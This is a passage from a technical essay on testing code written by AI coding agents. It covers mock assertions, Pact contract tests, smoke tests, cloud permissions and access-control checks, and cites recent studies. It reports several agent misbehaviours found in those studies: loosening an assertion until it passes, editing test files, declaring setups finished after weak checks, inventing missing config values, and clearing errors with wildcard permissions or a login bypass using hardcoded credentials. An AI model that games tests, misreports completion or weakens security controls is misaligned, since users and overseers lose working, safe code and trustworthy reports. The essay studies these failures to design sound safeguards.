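The researchers then manually classified how 660 generated suites differed from the originals. Among the agents' faulty suites, 67% in Java and 82% in Python had errors in the assertions about mocks. The most common problem was a missing assertion, which accounted for more than 44% in each language. DeepSeek alone more often gave the mocks the wrong responses. That contrast may rest on few cases, since DeepSeek's reported percentages are all multiples of one-seventh for Java and one-sixteenth for Python.

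One task shows how an agent can end up with a weak assertion. The original test, from the Zipkin project, required exactly two calls to a function that looks up a database version. Claude Code first wrote an assertion that expected one call, and the test failed. It then changed the assertion to "at least once", which passed but would accept any number of calls above zero. The agent had used the failure message to find an assertion that the code satisfied, but it hadn't recovered the stricter requirement.

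More time didn't solve this. With a limit of one minute per suite, the agents got about 11% of the Java tests and 6% of the Python tests to pass. With ten minutes, they got more than 90% to pass in both languages, but their assertions were no closer to the originals than with five. They also made little use of the extra time on Java, averaging 19.5 steps, up from 18.4. A faster test suite would give such an agent more chances to make its tests pass, but wouldn't necessarily make those tests stricter.

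Two features of the study probably made the agents look worse than they would in ordinary work. The researchers removed the code of the real dependencies, to imitate cases in which it isn't available, so the agents couldn't look up how a dependency behaved. They also treated the original suites as the standard, though some of those assertions are strict enough to fail correct code. If a programmer improved Zipkin's code to look up the database version once instead of twice, the original test would fail and the agent's looser one would pass. The planted faults are better evidence, because each changed how the code called its dependencies and the generated suites still missed some of them.

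## Contract tests

The assumption behind F3 is that the payments service expects a field named "order". A contract test can check this against the payments service itself without running the two services together.

### What the two services agree on

An interface contract specifies the form of the messages between two services. Most services exchange messages over HTTP, the protocol of the web. An HTTP contract covers the path a request goes to, the headers it must carry (labels that describe the message), the names and types of its fields, and the status codes that may come back, which are three-digit numbers that report the outcome. Codes in the 200s mean success, codes in the 400s mean a problem with the request, and codes in the 500s mean the server failed.

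A contract for the refund call might look like this:

```
POST /refunds
  Content-Type   application/json   (required header)
  order_id       string, required
  amount         integer, required
Answers
  201            refund made; includes refund_id, a string
  400            a required field is missing or has the wrong type
```

The refund service makes the request, so it is the consumer. The payments service answers it, so it is the provider.

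In Bertrand Meyer's design by contract, a function's "contract" is instead the set of conditions that must hold before it runs and the conditions it guarantees afterwards. *Invariant-Driven Automated Testing* (Ribeiro, 2026) applies this idea to web services, where the server must ensure the second set of conditions if the client respects the first. For example, a refund may not exceed what remains of the payment, and afterwards the remainder must have fallen by exactly the amount refunded. The contract above contains no conditions like these, so a payments service could satisfy it by answering every well-formed request with 201 and an invented `refund_id`, without ever moving any money.

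Schema validation is narrower than a contract test because it only compares a single message with a description of the allowed fields and types. If the refund service uses an outdated copy of that description, its requests can all pass validation and still fail at the payments service. An integration test is broader and could also expose F3, but it requires both services to be running, and a failure could come from either service or from the environment.

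### Recording what the consumer needs

*Consumer-Driven Contracts* (Robinson, 2006) describes a product search service with two consumers, a marketing application and a reseller's website. Each result has a field showing whether the product is in stock, which the provider has to fetch from an old and expensive inventory system. Neither consumer uses the field, but the provider can't remove it because both consumers check every result against the complete schema and would reject one without it.

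Robinson proposes that each consumer check only the fields it uses and give those expectations to the provider, which can run them as tests. The provider would then learn that it could safely drop the stock field, but that dropping the price would break both consumers.

Pact is a tool that automates this exchange. Pact's *Consumer Tests* describes the process, which for the refund call would go as follows:

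1. A developer of the refund service writes a unit test that runs its code against a mock supplied by Pact.
2. Pact writes the request, and the answer the test relies on, into a file. This file is the contract.
3. The refund team publishes the file to a broker, a shared store from which the payments team can fetch it.
4. When the payments team builds and tests its service, Pact replays the request against a locally running copy, with stand-ins for that service's own dependencies.
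5. Pact compares the real answer with the recorded one.

The response passes if it contains at least the data the consumer expects. Extra fields are allowed, so the payments team can add to its responses without asking anyone.

A refund service with F3 would produce a contract containing roughly this:

```json
{
  "request": {
    "method": "POST",
    "path": "/refunds",
    "body": {"order": "A17", "amount": 5000}
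  },
  "response": {"status": 201}
}
```

The refund team's own test passes, because Pact's mock accepts "order" just as the earlier mock did. The replay exposes the fault, because the payments service doesn't find `order_id` and returns 400, where the file requires 201. If the payments service accepted refunds without an order number, it would return 201 and F3 would pass again.

An agent could repair F3 quickly from such a result. In *LLM Agents for Generating Microservice-based Applications* (Yellin, 2025), language models made similar mistakes when they wrote small web services from a specification. For example, their code returned status 400 for a missing login token where the specification required 401. The test errors gave the model enough information to correct the codes. The newest model in that study was OpenAI's o3-mini, so today's agents probably make fewer such mistakes.

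The method works only if the recorded request is the one the program sends. According to Pact's documentation, a common mistake is to use a generic HTTP client in the test instead of the consumer's own code. With a generic client, a developer could type the correct `order_id` into the test while the refund service still sends `order`. The provider also has to be in the right state for the replay. If order A17 doesn't exist in the test copy of the payments service, a correct request may fail.

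The pattern also needs a cooperative provider. Robinson limits it to a single company or a closed group of services whose owners know one another. An outside bank that provided the payments service would be unlikely to run the shop's contract file every time it changed its code, so the shop would have to work from whatever specification the bank published.

### Generating requests from a specification

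Many providers publish such a specification in OpenAPI, a standard format for describing the requests a service accepts and the responses it returns. A specification-driven tool reads the file, generates requests from it and checks the responses. Schemathesis, one of these tools, uses property-based testing, in which a program generates many inputs and checks that a general rule holds for all of them.

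The tool might send the payments service a refund request with no order number, one with a word instead of a number for the amount, and one with an enormous amount. Developers rarely write hundreds of such cases by hand. Tools usually judge the responses by a crude rule that counts any unexpected status code in the 500s as a failure. Some also check whether the response matches the specification.

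These requests test the payments service, but F3 is in the refund service, so the payments service could pass every generated test while F3 remained. To catch F3 with the same file, the shop would have to check the refund service's outgoing requests against it, perhaps with a mock generated from the specification. That mock would reject a request without `order_id`, and the original unit test would fail.

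Researchers usually compare these tools on one service at a time. In *RESTberus*, Toniutti, Baldo and colleagues (2026) instead ran six of them, including Schemathesis, against two applications whose services made real calls to one another. One was a train booking system with 41 services, and the other was a veterinary clinic system with seven. Each tool sent 10,000 requests per run, and the researchers traced every error through the chain of calls to find where it arose.

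On average, 11.7% of the distinct failures each tool found arose in a service behind the one it was testing. The share ranged from 8.1% for Schemathesis, which found the most failures overall, to 14.7% for DeepREST. None of these failures could have appeared if mocks had replaced the other services.

That percentage partly reflects how Toniutti and colleagues prepared the booking system. Its services originally had fallbacks that could return an empty answer or even "200 OK" when a call to another service failed. The researchers removed these because they would have hidden such failures from the tools. They also cut the time a service waited for another from five seconds to half a second, which may have created some failures that the original system would have avoided. The result is good evidence that isolated tests miss real failures, but a poor estimate of how many a system in production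 would have.

The fallbacks also matter for F3. If the refund service returned "200 OK" whenever the payments service rejected its request, a tool that checked only status codes would report no error.

### Fifty dollars or fifty cents

Contract tests miss F4 even when the contract is accurate and both teams test against it. The refund service sends 50 for a $50 refund, which is wrong by a factor of 100. The contract requires an integer, and 50 is an integer, so the payments service accepts the request and returns 201. Pact's documentation recommends that contract tests focus on messages and leave behaviour to other tests.

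A different refund amount might have exposed the fault. If the test had refunded $49.99 and the faulty service simply divided 4,999 cents by 100, it would have sent 49.99, which isn't an integer, and the payments service would have returned a 400 error. But if the faulty service rounded to whole dollars, the request would still have passed.

The teams could rename the field to `amount_cents`, so that a programmer or an agent that reads the name is much less likely to send dollars. But nothing enforces the unit, because `{"amount_cents": 50}` is a valid request for a refund of 50 cents even if the caller meant 50 dollars.

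They could also add a range rule, such as a minimum of 100 cents, which would reject the faulty $50 refund. But the rule would catch the fault only in refunds of less than $100. The service with F4 sends a $150 refund as 150, for example, which is above the minimum. The rule would also block legitimate refunds of less than a dollar. A maximum wouldn't help, because F4 makes every amount too small.

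The most reliable check covers several calls. If the payments service can report how much of a payment is still refundable, a full refund should leave nothing:

```python
def test_full_refund_leaves_nothing():
    order = pay_for_order(5000)
    refund_service.refund(order, 5000)
    assert payments.refundable(order) == 0
```

With F4, 4,950 cents would remain and the test would fail. The test has to start at the refund service, where the amount is still correct. A test that started at the payments service could check that a request for 50 reduces the remainder by 50, but it would pass, because the payments service correctly deducts the amount it receives. The test that catches F4 needs both services running, so it is an integration test that checks a rule about money.

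### Adding meaning to the contract

Some researchers have tried to write such rules into the API specification so that a tool can test them automatically. Ribeiro's 2021 master's thesis, which appeared online in 2026, introduced a language for these rules, APOSTL, and a testing tool, PETIT. The rules use requests that the service already supports. For example, in an application that manages tournaments, a request for a player must return 404 ("not found") before that player is added and 200 afterwards.

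Ribeiro planted six faults in the application, such as a deletion that removed the wrong player. PETIT grouped the requests by whether they create data, change or delete it, or only read it, and the user chose the order of the three groups. Of the six possible orders, three exposed all six faults, one exposed three faults, and two exposed only two.

The rules were the same every time, so the difference came from the order of the calls. In the weaker orders, PETIT tried to change or delete data before creating any. The service rejected these requests, PETIT recorded the rejections as expected behavior, and the faulty code for successful deletions never ran. PETIT also tested each operation only once per run, so it couldn't fill a tournament with room for several players and check whether the limit was enforced. A tool with that restriction would also miss F8, which appears only after two refunds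 on one order.

Ribeiro, Mamede and Ferreira (2026) addressed the problem of call order in *Systematic API Testing Through Model Checking and Executable Contracts*. Their language, GLACIER, also expresses conditions in first-order logic, so a condition can apply to every member of a collection. One GLACIER condition requires that no tournament have more players than its capacity. Their tool, ICEPICK, generates many of the simpler conditions from the OpenAPI file. A developer then writes a simplified mathematical model of the service, and a program called a model checker works out every state the model can reach. ICEPICK then generates sequences of calls that visit all those states.

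Researchers tested ICEPICK on a tournament application with three faults. They had planted two and discovered the third by accident during early tests. One fault affected cancelled enrolments: the service deleted the enrolment and gave the same response as a correct version, but left the player on the tournament's list. Checking that response alone could not have revealed the fault. ICEPICK found all three faults, even with a model containing only one player, one tournament and one enrolment.

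Ribeiro and colleagues also added conditions by hand, but these exposed no further faults. All three faults broke rules that a tool can guess from the kind of request, such as the rule that deleted data should be gone. The shop may still need handwritten conditions, because no tool can guess from the word "integer" that an amount is in cents. Ribeiro and colleagues expect such conditions to matter more for faults specific to an application, but they didn't test any faults of that kind.

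The shop would also have to choose the right condition. The closest equivalent to the capacity rule is that refunds on an order may not exceed the payment. A refund that breaks this rule would expose F1, but F4 satisfies it because 50 cents is less than $50. To catch F4, the condition has to be an equality, as in the full-refund test.

The method also scales poorly. With two players, two tournaments and two enrolments, ICEPICK ran 721 sequences in under three minutes. With three of each, it produced about 312,000 sequences, which was too many to run. The method depends on a well-built API as well. On one poorly described service, ICEPICK reported 97 errors in less than a second, but all of them came from requests whose contents the specification didn't define. For another service, it couldn't generate conditions at all.

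### Two agents, one interface

Two agents changing a program at the same time can create mismatches like F3 between functions as well as services. In one case from *CooperBench* (2026), an agent told its partner that it had renamed `edit_file` to `edit_files` and made it handle several files. The partner kept working from the old version it could see. After the merge, a list of files reached code that expected a single name, and the command failed.

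*Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) measured how often separately tested code changes can fail when combined. A script changed how other code must call 12 helper functions from Django, a framework for building websites. Meanwhile, an agent that couldn't see the change wrote code that used the functions. In 105 of 108 runs, the two changes merged without a conflict and passed their tests separately, but failed together. When the agent received a message describing the finished change, 89 of 108 runs succeeded.

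Only one of 834 runs failed this way on pairs of real Django pull requests that people had already reviewed and merged. Xia and colleagues suggest that developers and reviewers had already made those changes compatible. The constructed tasks, by contrast, guaranteed a breaking change. The failure rate for agents' unreviewed work presumably lies between these two, but they don't narrow it down much.

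In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave agents pairs of tasks that could succeed only if both halves used the same interface. One agent running Claude Opus 4.8, given both tasks, solved 86% of the pairs. Two such agents, each unaware of the other, solved 57%. In 53% of the failures on these tasks, the halves merged cleanly but did not match in a name, a function's inputs or the shape of the data.

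Telling the agents about each other raised the success rate only to 60%, and letting them exchange messages raised it to 63%. The rate reached 71% when the researchers told them to announce each intended change and agree on it with the other agent before continuing. The samples were small, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

In another part of the study, Mediratta and colleagues let agents run the tests they would be scored on. They couldn't do this when two agents each built half of an interface, because the only test needed both halves. A contract test is designed for this situation, since each side can run it alone. They didn't try one, so how much it would help is unknown.

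Mismatches seem much rarer when one agent coordinates the others. In *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 1,062 runs in which a main agent could hand out work to sub-agents. Of the 804 coordination problems they found, only five came from a missing agreement about an interface. In one, a sub-agent wrote code that returned file permissions as an integer, while another wrote tests that expected text such as "755". The first combined test run produced nine failures, which the main agent had to resolve. These tasks weren't chosen to require a shared interface, which probably explains part of the difference from Mediratta and colleagues' results.

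### Who may change the contract

If one agent edits both services, the two sides are more likely to match, but the contract protects less. If the replay fails because of F3, the agent could make the test pass by correcting the field name in the refund service, changing the payments service to read "order", or making `order_id` optional in the contract and the payments service. The second change would break any other service that still sends `order_id`, and the third would allow refunds that belong to no order.

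Robinson describes a consumer-driven contract as an obligation that comes from outside the provider. That is no longer true if the agent that changes the provider can also rewrite the contract. The shop can prevent this by requiring someone responsible for the consumer to approve every change to the contract file, for example through the protected branches that AWS recommends. The approver would only have to read a few lines, rather than everything the agent changed in both services.

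The shop can also make sure that the tests use the approved contract whatever the agent does. Xia and colleagues found that their agents sometimes edited test files, which could distort the results, so they restored the original tests before grading. An automated build could likewise restore the approved contract files before running the tests, so that a proposed change would have no effect until someone approved it.

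Approval would not stop F4, because an agent can introduce it without changing the contract. The approver would have nothing to review, and `amount` would still be an integer.

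## Smoke tests

Unit and contract tests run in an environment that a developer or an agent has prepared, usually on one machine. A smoke test runs against the deployed system. It tries each main function once, in the simplest way, and checks none of them closely. For the shop, it might load the front page, place an order and request one refund. A failure means the system is too broken to be worth testing further.

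The term "smoke test" comes from plumbing and electronics. Plumbers blow smoke into new pipes before letting in water, because escaping smoke does less damage than leaking water. Engineers borrowed the phrase for switching on a new circuit board, which they switch off if it smokes. Programmers then applied it to the daily build, a complete version of a program that a team compiled automatically every day or night. If the build failed its smoke test, nobody wasted time installing it. Most teams now build many times a day.

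Some programmers call any short, broad set of tests a smoke test, even if it consists of unit tests. Here the term covers only tests of a deployed system, which is also how AWS uses it.

An end-to-end test also sends requests to a running system, but it runs a task from start to finish and checks the outcome, for example that a customer who returns a $50 book gets $50 back. A health check is a small request that the hosting platform sends to a service every few seconds, so the platform can restart the service if it doesn't respond. Production monitoring tracks errors and delays in customers' own requests, so it usually reveals a fault only after it has affected someone.

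A health check can pass without showing that the service works. In *FDE-Bench*, Ding, Zhan and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of deployment tasks and then tried to cheat it. A health check that tested nothing passed the readiness stage, and only the later checks of the service's behavior caught it.

### F5 in a preview environment

Suppose the refund service reads the payments service's address from a setting called `PAYMENTS_URL` each time it sends a refund. With F5, that setting has no value in the deployed environment.

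The unit tests pass because they give the code a mock payments service and never look up the address. The refund team's half of the contract test also passes, because the test supplies the address of Pact's mock. The payments team's half passes because it replays the recorded request without running the refund service.

The agent then starts a smoke test:

1. A script builds a container image, which packages the program with the libraries it lists so that other machines can run it.
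2. The script deploys a preview environment from the configuration files in the repository. It contains the refund service, a test copy of the payments service and a database with a few test orders.
3. When the health checks pass, the test sends one real request through each main path.
4. The agent reads the status codes and, if a request failed, the logs.
5. The script deletes the environment.

The request for the refund path might look like this:

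```python
def test_refund_path():
    answer = requests.post(
        PREVIEW + "/refunds",
        json={"order_id": "T1", "amount": 5000, "requester": "test-customer"},
        timeout=10,
    )
    assert answer.status_code == 201
```

The image builds, the service starts and its health check passes, because the code doesn't need the payments address until someone requests a refund. The refund request then returns 500. The status code doesn't give the cause, but the log contains `KeyError: 'PAYMENTS_URL'`, which is enough for the agent to find the fault.

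Detailed error messages seem to help models a great deal. In *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2025) asked six language models to write infrastructure code, the files that describe the servers, databases and other resources a cloud provider should create. When a deployment failed, the researchers first told the models only the stage at which it had failed, which helped them complete roughly another 5% to 18% of the tasks. Full error messages then added 28% to 51%, although the models also had twice as many attempts at that point.

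The agent should repair F5 in the configuration files. If it types the address into the running environment by hand, the next refund will succeed, but the repair will be lost when the environment is deleted. Ding and colleagues guarded against this by collecting only the submitted files, deleting the live system and rebuilding it before grading. The shop can do the same by requiring a pass in a fresh preview environment.

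An agent might also make up an address. When a required value was missing, some of the models in Zhang and colleagues' study invented one, and AWS rejected the invented values because they referred to nothing that existed. A refund service with an invented address would start normally and pass its health check, but the refund request would fail.

Even a genuine pass applies only to the preview environment. The test copy of the payments service has its own address, so `PAYMENTS_URL` could be correct there but unset in production. The shop therefore needs to run the smoke test again right after each release, using its own order so that no customer is charged.

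### Other faults that appear only after deployment

A developer's machine may already have a package that the program needs but doesn't list. The program then works for the developer and fails on a clean machine. Reading the code isn't a reliable way to find such gaps. According to *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026), 90% of the 100 Python repositories in *SetupX* passed a check that looked for missing imports without running anything, but only 38% passed when the packages were actually imported inside the container. *SetupX* (2026) gives the example of acme, a project that depends on strictly matched versions of optional machine-learning libraries. The SetupX agent failed to set it up even after several retries.

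The wrong version of the right package can also stop a program. In *Specification-Driven DevOps for Multi-Service Environments*, Grynets, Fursov and colleagues (2026) had a language model write the container set-up for three multi-service applications. All three eventually worked, but one needed the Rust programming language updated from version 1.85 to 1.88.

Network rules can also cause failures. If a firewall blocks the route from the refund service to the payments service, the request usually hangs until it times out. A test that runs a mock inside itself won't catch this, because the request never passes through the firewall.

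Databases can fail in a similar way when a new version of the program needs a new column. A script called a migration has to add that column to the deployed database. If the migration fails or never runs, the program will try to write to a column that doesn't exist. A preview environment may not reveal a faulty migration, because adding a required column to an empty table normally works. The same migration can fail in production, where thousands of existing refunds have no value for that column. The preview database therefore needs some realistic old records.

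Refused cloud permissions, as in F6, also belong to this group.

### What local emulators can replace

An emulator imitates a cloud service on the developer's own machine. AWS recommends emulators as the default way for agents to test, because they give results in seconds instead of minutes. Its SAM tool can run programs written for Lambda, a service that runs code on request, behind a local imitation of the gateway that receives web requests. DynamoDB Local imitates the DynamoDB database. For services that run in containers, the agent can build and start the same image it will later deploy.

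Such a run exposes many faults that mocks hide. If the image lacks a package, the program fails locally too. DynamoDB Local can also reject a malformed database request that a simple mock would accept.

A local run would probably miss F5, though, because it takes its settings from the local machine, where the developer or agent has presumably entered an address for the payments service. It would probably also miss faults in firewall rules and other settings that exist only in the cloud account. AWS acknowledges that some services cannot be fully emulated. For applications that use its messaging services SNS and SQS, it suggests deploying a few small, isolated resources in the real cloud and testing against those.

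Zhang and colleagues found that 42.7% of the infrastructure files that passed their offline syntax checks failed to deploy on AWS. A file might, for example, refer to an outdated machine image or to a service that isn't available in the chosen region. They didn't try emulators, which might have caught some of these errors.

### How often AI-written projects start

Vangala, Adibifar and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)*, gave 100 prompts to each of three coding agents: Claude Code with Opus 4.1, OpenAI's Codex, and Gemini with 2.5 Pro. The prompts asked for everything needed to run the project on a clean machine. The researchers then installed only what the agent had listed and tried to run the result. Of the 300 projects, 205 (68.3%) ran without repair. The rate was 73% for Claude Code, 72% for Gemini and 60% for Codex. Python projects ran much more often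 (89.2%) than JavaScript (61.9%) or Java (44.0%) projects.

Of the 95 failures, 50 came from ordinary coding mistakes, such as uninitialised variables and wrong file paths, and another 16 were projects too malformed to process. Only ten came from a missing package and four from a conflict with the environment. Most of the failures therefore had little to do with deployment, and an agent would probably have noticed many of them by running its program once on any machine. This makes the study stronger evidence for running the code somewhere than for running it in the cloud specifically.

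*ABC-Bench* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on completing existing open-source web services, and 92 of the tasks also required them to write the container set-up. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced a service that built and started in about 78% of attempts, while GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 did so in fewer than half. Services that started passed their functional tests about 80% of the time or more with each of these models. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek, getting the program to start was therefore a bigger obstacle than getting its functions right.

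Newer models do better, at least on some tasks. Ding and colleagues gave seven models from 2026 the same 136 tasks, in which the agent wrote or repaired only the deployment configuration and the application's code stayed the same. Of 952 attempts, 52 failed to build and 110 built but never ran stably. The other 83% ran stably. The share that also met every other requirement ranged from 52.9% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite to 75.0% for Gemini 3.6 Flash. In a separate trial of 12 tasks, a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, solved 11, and the description of the twelfth had left out a step that the grader performed.

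Research software is harder to get running. In *DeployBench* (2026), five frontier models tried to set up the code of 51 published research projects on bare machines, with success rates from 7.8% to 51.0%. In 102 of the 181 failures, the agent had decided to stop. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* attributes these cases to agents that considered the setup complete after checks that didn't fully verify the task.

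Other researchers report the same habit. *ResearchEnvBench* (2026) describes environments in which the packages were installed and most imports worked, but the project's own training program failed, sometimes because a logging tool such as wandb was missing. *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* (2026) reports that agents declared large applications complete before they had deployed all the services. A smoke test written in advance would help because the agent would no longer choose which check it must pass to finish the job.

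Zhang and colleagues tested models on 153 tasks in CloudFormation, AWS's own format for infrastructure code. On the first attempt, between 20.8% (o3-mini) and 30.2% (Claude 3.5) of the files deployed. With up to 15 attempts and error messages in between, the range was 55.2% (GPT-4o) to 95.5% (Claude 3.5). The most common error, at 14.7% of the total, was a parameter without a value, much like F5. Today's models would presumably do better on the first attempt, but the large gain from error messages is still a good argument for letting agents deploy and try again.

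### The price of a real deployment

A preview environment takes minutes to create, so an agent gets far fewer rounds in an hour than it does with unit tests. It makes sense to run the unit and contract tests first and deploy only a version that has passed them. Each preview environment also costs money until it is deleted. If the deletion script crashes, the charges continue, so the shop might set every environment to expire after an hour or so.

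Intermittent failures can be more troublesome than either of these drawbacks. A test may fail because a database takes longer than usual to start or a busy machine responds too slowly. Ding and colleagues tried to reduce such failures by requiring services to stay stable for a period. Even so, two of the runs they used to validate their tasks failed when the machine was short of memory and passed when it was idle.

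The more requests a smoke test sends, the more likely it is to fail on correct code. Suppose a test sends 12 requests and each has a 1% chance of failing for reasons unrelated to the code. The chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11%, so roughly one correct version in nine would fail the test.

An agent misled by such a failure might lengthen a time limit, which is fairly harmless. It might instead add a "200 OK" fallback, like those in the train booking system, that would hide real failures from later smoke tests.

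Repeating each failed request once would cut the rate of false fails to about 0.1%, but it would also hide real faults that occur only some of the time. If one refund in ten fails, a single request exposes the fault 10% of the time, but a request with one retry does so only 1% of the time. A better rule might be to rerun the unchanged version in a fresh environment before editing anything, and to record the first failure even if the second run passes. F5 would fail both times with the same line in the log.

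### When the answer is wrong

A smoke test mostly shows that each path returns a response, and much less often that the response is correct. A service with F4 passes the smoke test, as it passed the contract tests, because the payments service returns 201 even though the amount is wrong. The shop could add an assertion about the amount, but someone would have to work out the correct value for every path, and the smoke test would gradually become a slower set of end-to-end tests.

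Many deployed systems turn out to be wrong. In Ding and colleagues' benchmark, 790 attempts produced a system that started and ran stably, but 97 of these failed the behaviour tests and another 54 broke some other requirement, such as a limit on image size.

The gap was much wider in *ScarfBench* (Pavuluri, McGinn and colleagues, 2026), where agents had to move Java applications from one framework to another without changing the applications' behaviour. In the strongest run on complete applications, by Claude Code with Opus 4.6, 87% of the migrated versions compiled and 40% started, but the average score on the behaviour tests was 12%. Of that agent's failures at the testing stage, 41% were missing pages or addresses, which a smoke test can reveal by sending one request to each path. Another 35% were wrong content, which a smoke test that checks only status codes would miss.

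*BackendForge* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much even a broad set of tests can miss. The researchers had models write 56 web services from detailed specifications, then ran 7,250 tests on the deployed services, far more than any smoke test contains. GPT-5.5 passed every test on 55.4% of the services. When the researchers added 640 tests (8.8% more), its success rate fell to 28.6%, and Claude Opus 4.7's fell from 58.9% to 17.9%. The new tests checked things such as who may see which data, which inputs the service must refuse, and what else should change when a record does. None mainly checked whether a path existed or had the right form. The drop is steep partly because the researchers kept only tests that had exposed a fault in their own reference version, which made the new tests harder than average.

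A smoke test that sends only ordinary requests can't detect missing network segmentation, because those requests succeed with or without it. The three applications that Grynets and colleagues deployed all worked, but the model had left out the segmentation that the original developers had used to keep some services apart.

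## Missing permissions

"Missing permission" can mean two opposite faults. One is a missing grant, where the program lacks a permission it needs, so a legitimate action fails. In F6, for example, the refund service's cloud role isn't allowed to write to the refunds table. The other is a missing check, where the program doesn't check whether a user is allowed to do something, so a forbidden action succeeds. In F7, for example, a stranger who knows an order number can trigger a refund on it.

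A missing grant causes an error as soon as someone legitimately uses the affected function, but a missing check causes no error. Honest customers could use a refund service with F7 for years without noticing anything wrong.

### How the cloud handles a write

When the refund service tries to save a refund, the cloud provider's permission system checks the identity making the request (the service's role), the action (writing an item) and the resource (the refunds table) against the policies, or lists of rules, that apply to that role. AWS denies requests by default. It permits the write only if a rule allows that action on that resource and no rule forbids it.

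The rule that the refund service needs might look like this:

```json
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Action": "dynamodb:PutItem",
  "Resource": "arn:aws:dynamodb:eu-west-1:111122223333:table/refunds"
}
```

`PutItem` writes an item to the DynamoDB database, and the long string identifies the table. Leaving out this rule is enough to create F6, even if no other rule forbids the write.

Neither the mock table in the unit tests nor the DynamoDB Local emulator applies these policies, so neither can expose F6. A smoke test can catch F6 only if it performs the write under the deployed program's role. A health check that reads from the table will pass if the role can read. A refund from a copy of the service on the developer's machine may also succeed, because that copy probably runs with the developer's credentials, which usually allow much more.

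The smoke test that exposed F5 requests a real refund, so it would normally expose F6 too. The payments service pays the refund, the database rejects the record, and the refund service returns 500. If the refund service ignores the database error and returns 201, the test passes. The test would catch this case if it then looked up the refund in the table.

F6 can also cost the shop money. Suppose the service checks the same table for earlier refunds. A customer who paid $50 requests a refund and receives the money, but sees an error. She tries again, the service finds no earlier refund, and she receives another $50. The code that enforces the refund limit is correct, but it relies on records that the database rejected.

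### The wildcard repair

When AWS refuses a request, the error message normally names the role, the action and the table, so an agent can add exactly the missing rule. The agent could instead write `dynamodb:*` as the action and `*` as the resource, where the asterisk matches anything. The smoke test would pass, but the refund service could then delete every DynamoDB table in the account.

Under the principle of least privilege, a program should have only the permissions it needs. A test that checks only whether refunds work can't catch a violation, because an extra permission never makes a working refund fail. The wildcard even makes the test more likely to pass, since it also prevents later permission denials.

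Overly broad grants are common. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) examined the policies of roughly 790 real serverless applications, whose code a cloud provider runs on request. It found at least one wildcard permission in 184 of them (23.3%), and only 52 (6.6%) followed the recommended practice of giving each function its own policy. These figures don't separate agents' work from people's, but they suggest that agents' training data contains many wildcards.

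*Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) provides more direct evidence that agents sometimes clear an error by weakening a security control. The researchers audited 200 publicly deployed web applications written almost entirely by Claude Code or Lovable, a platform that builds applications from prompts. They attributed 100 of the 1,186 vulnerabilities they found to such repairs. In one case, the agent got around a login error by adding a route that skipped the normal login and used credentials written into the code. Few of the access-control faults in the audit were in configuration files, so it provides little evidence about how often agents choose wildcards.

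To catch an excessive grant, the shop needs a second test that attempts something forbidden under the same role:

```python
def test_refund_role_cannot_read_payroll():
    with pytest.raises(AccessDenied):
        as_refund_role.read(table="payroll", key="E1")
```

This test passes only if the read fails with an `AccessDenied` error, because a read can also fail when the table doesn't exist or the network is down.

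The test rejects a wildcard that covers every table, but it would accept `dynamodb:*` on the refunds table alone, which still lets the service delete its own records. If the database had 10 kinds of action and 20 tables, a service that needed two of the 200 possible permissions would leave 198 to test. The shop could test the few most damaging ones and have a script reject any policy file that contains a wildcard, with exceptions for the few actions that require one. It could also compare the policy with what the code does, as *Permissions on the Loose* does with PrivLess, a tool that infers the necessary permissions from the code's observed behaviour.

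### A refund on a stranger's order

The cloud's permission system can't prevent F7. The refund service's role must be able to record refunds for every customer, and the permission system has no information about which customer is behind a given write, so the service itself must check who owns the order.

Logging in establishes who the user is (authentication), but the program must also check what that user may do (authorization). *ABSENTIA* (2026) gives an example of code that requires a login and then returns an invoice without checking that it belongs to the user. *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026) distinguishes function-level faults, such as an ordinary customer reaching a supervisor's page, from object-level faults, where a user changes an identifier in a request and reaches someone else's data. F7 is an object-level fault.

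*Suspected Until Inspected* (2026) defines what a sufficient object-level check must do. It must act for the authenticated caller, concern the object in question, end the request if it fails and be strong enough for the operation. It must also come before the access on every path through the code. Suppose Ana tries to get a refund on Ben's order. The refund service could have a check and still let her through in several ways:

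- It trusts a name in the message, as the smoke test's `requester` field would allow, and Ana enters Ben's.
- It checks that Ana has placed an order, but not that she placed this one.
- It logs a warning about the mismatch and pays anyway.
- It lets anyone who may view an order refund it, and Ben has shared the tracking page with Ana.

A test that a program refuses a forbidden action is a negative test. For F7, it could look like this:

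```python
def test_customer_cannot_refund_someone_elses_order():
    order = paid_order(owner="ben", amount=5000)
    answer = request_refund(order, amount=5000, logged_in_as="ana")
    assert answer.status_code in (403, 404)
    assert refunded(order) == 0
```

Status 403 means "forbidden". The test also accepts 404, because some services respond as if the order didn't exist so that strangers can't find out which order numbers are real. The last line is there in case the service pays first and refuses afterwards. It's easy to forget such a line. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a file-deletion test from an older benchmark, SALLM, that checked for the expected error message but not whether the protected file was still there.

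As with the refund limit, the shop also needs a test of the allowed case, in which Ben requests the refund and gets it. The functional tests in the benchmark from *Detect--Repair--Verify for LLM-Generated Code* (2026) check that an action succeeds for authorized roles and fails for unauthorized ones.

The negative test can run as a unit test, with a mock that returns Ben as the order's owner. The test should call the code that receives refund requests, because a test of the ownership rule alone would pass even if no other code called the rule. Wu and colleagues found that one model, GLM-5.3, sometimes wrote checks that its code never called.

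The contract test between the refund service and the payments service can't catch F7, because their messages include an order number and an amount but don't identify the requester. A contract between the shop's website and the refund service could include the refusal if the replay starts with an order that belongs to Ben.

In a preview environment, the test can use two customers who log in as real ones do. This version takes the longest, but it also shows whether the login system passes the right identity to the refund service.

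### Why test suites leave it out

Many tests cover only the "happy path", where everything goes as intended, because they come from a list of what users should be able to do. "Customers can get a refund" naturally leads to a test in which a customer gets a refund. The rule that strangers can't get one may seem too obvious to write down.

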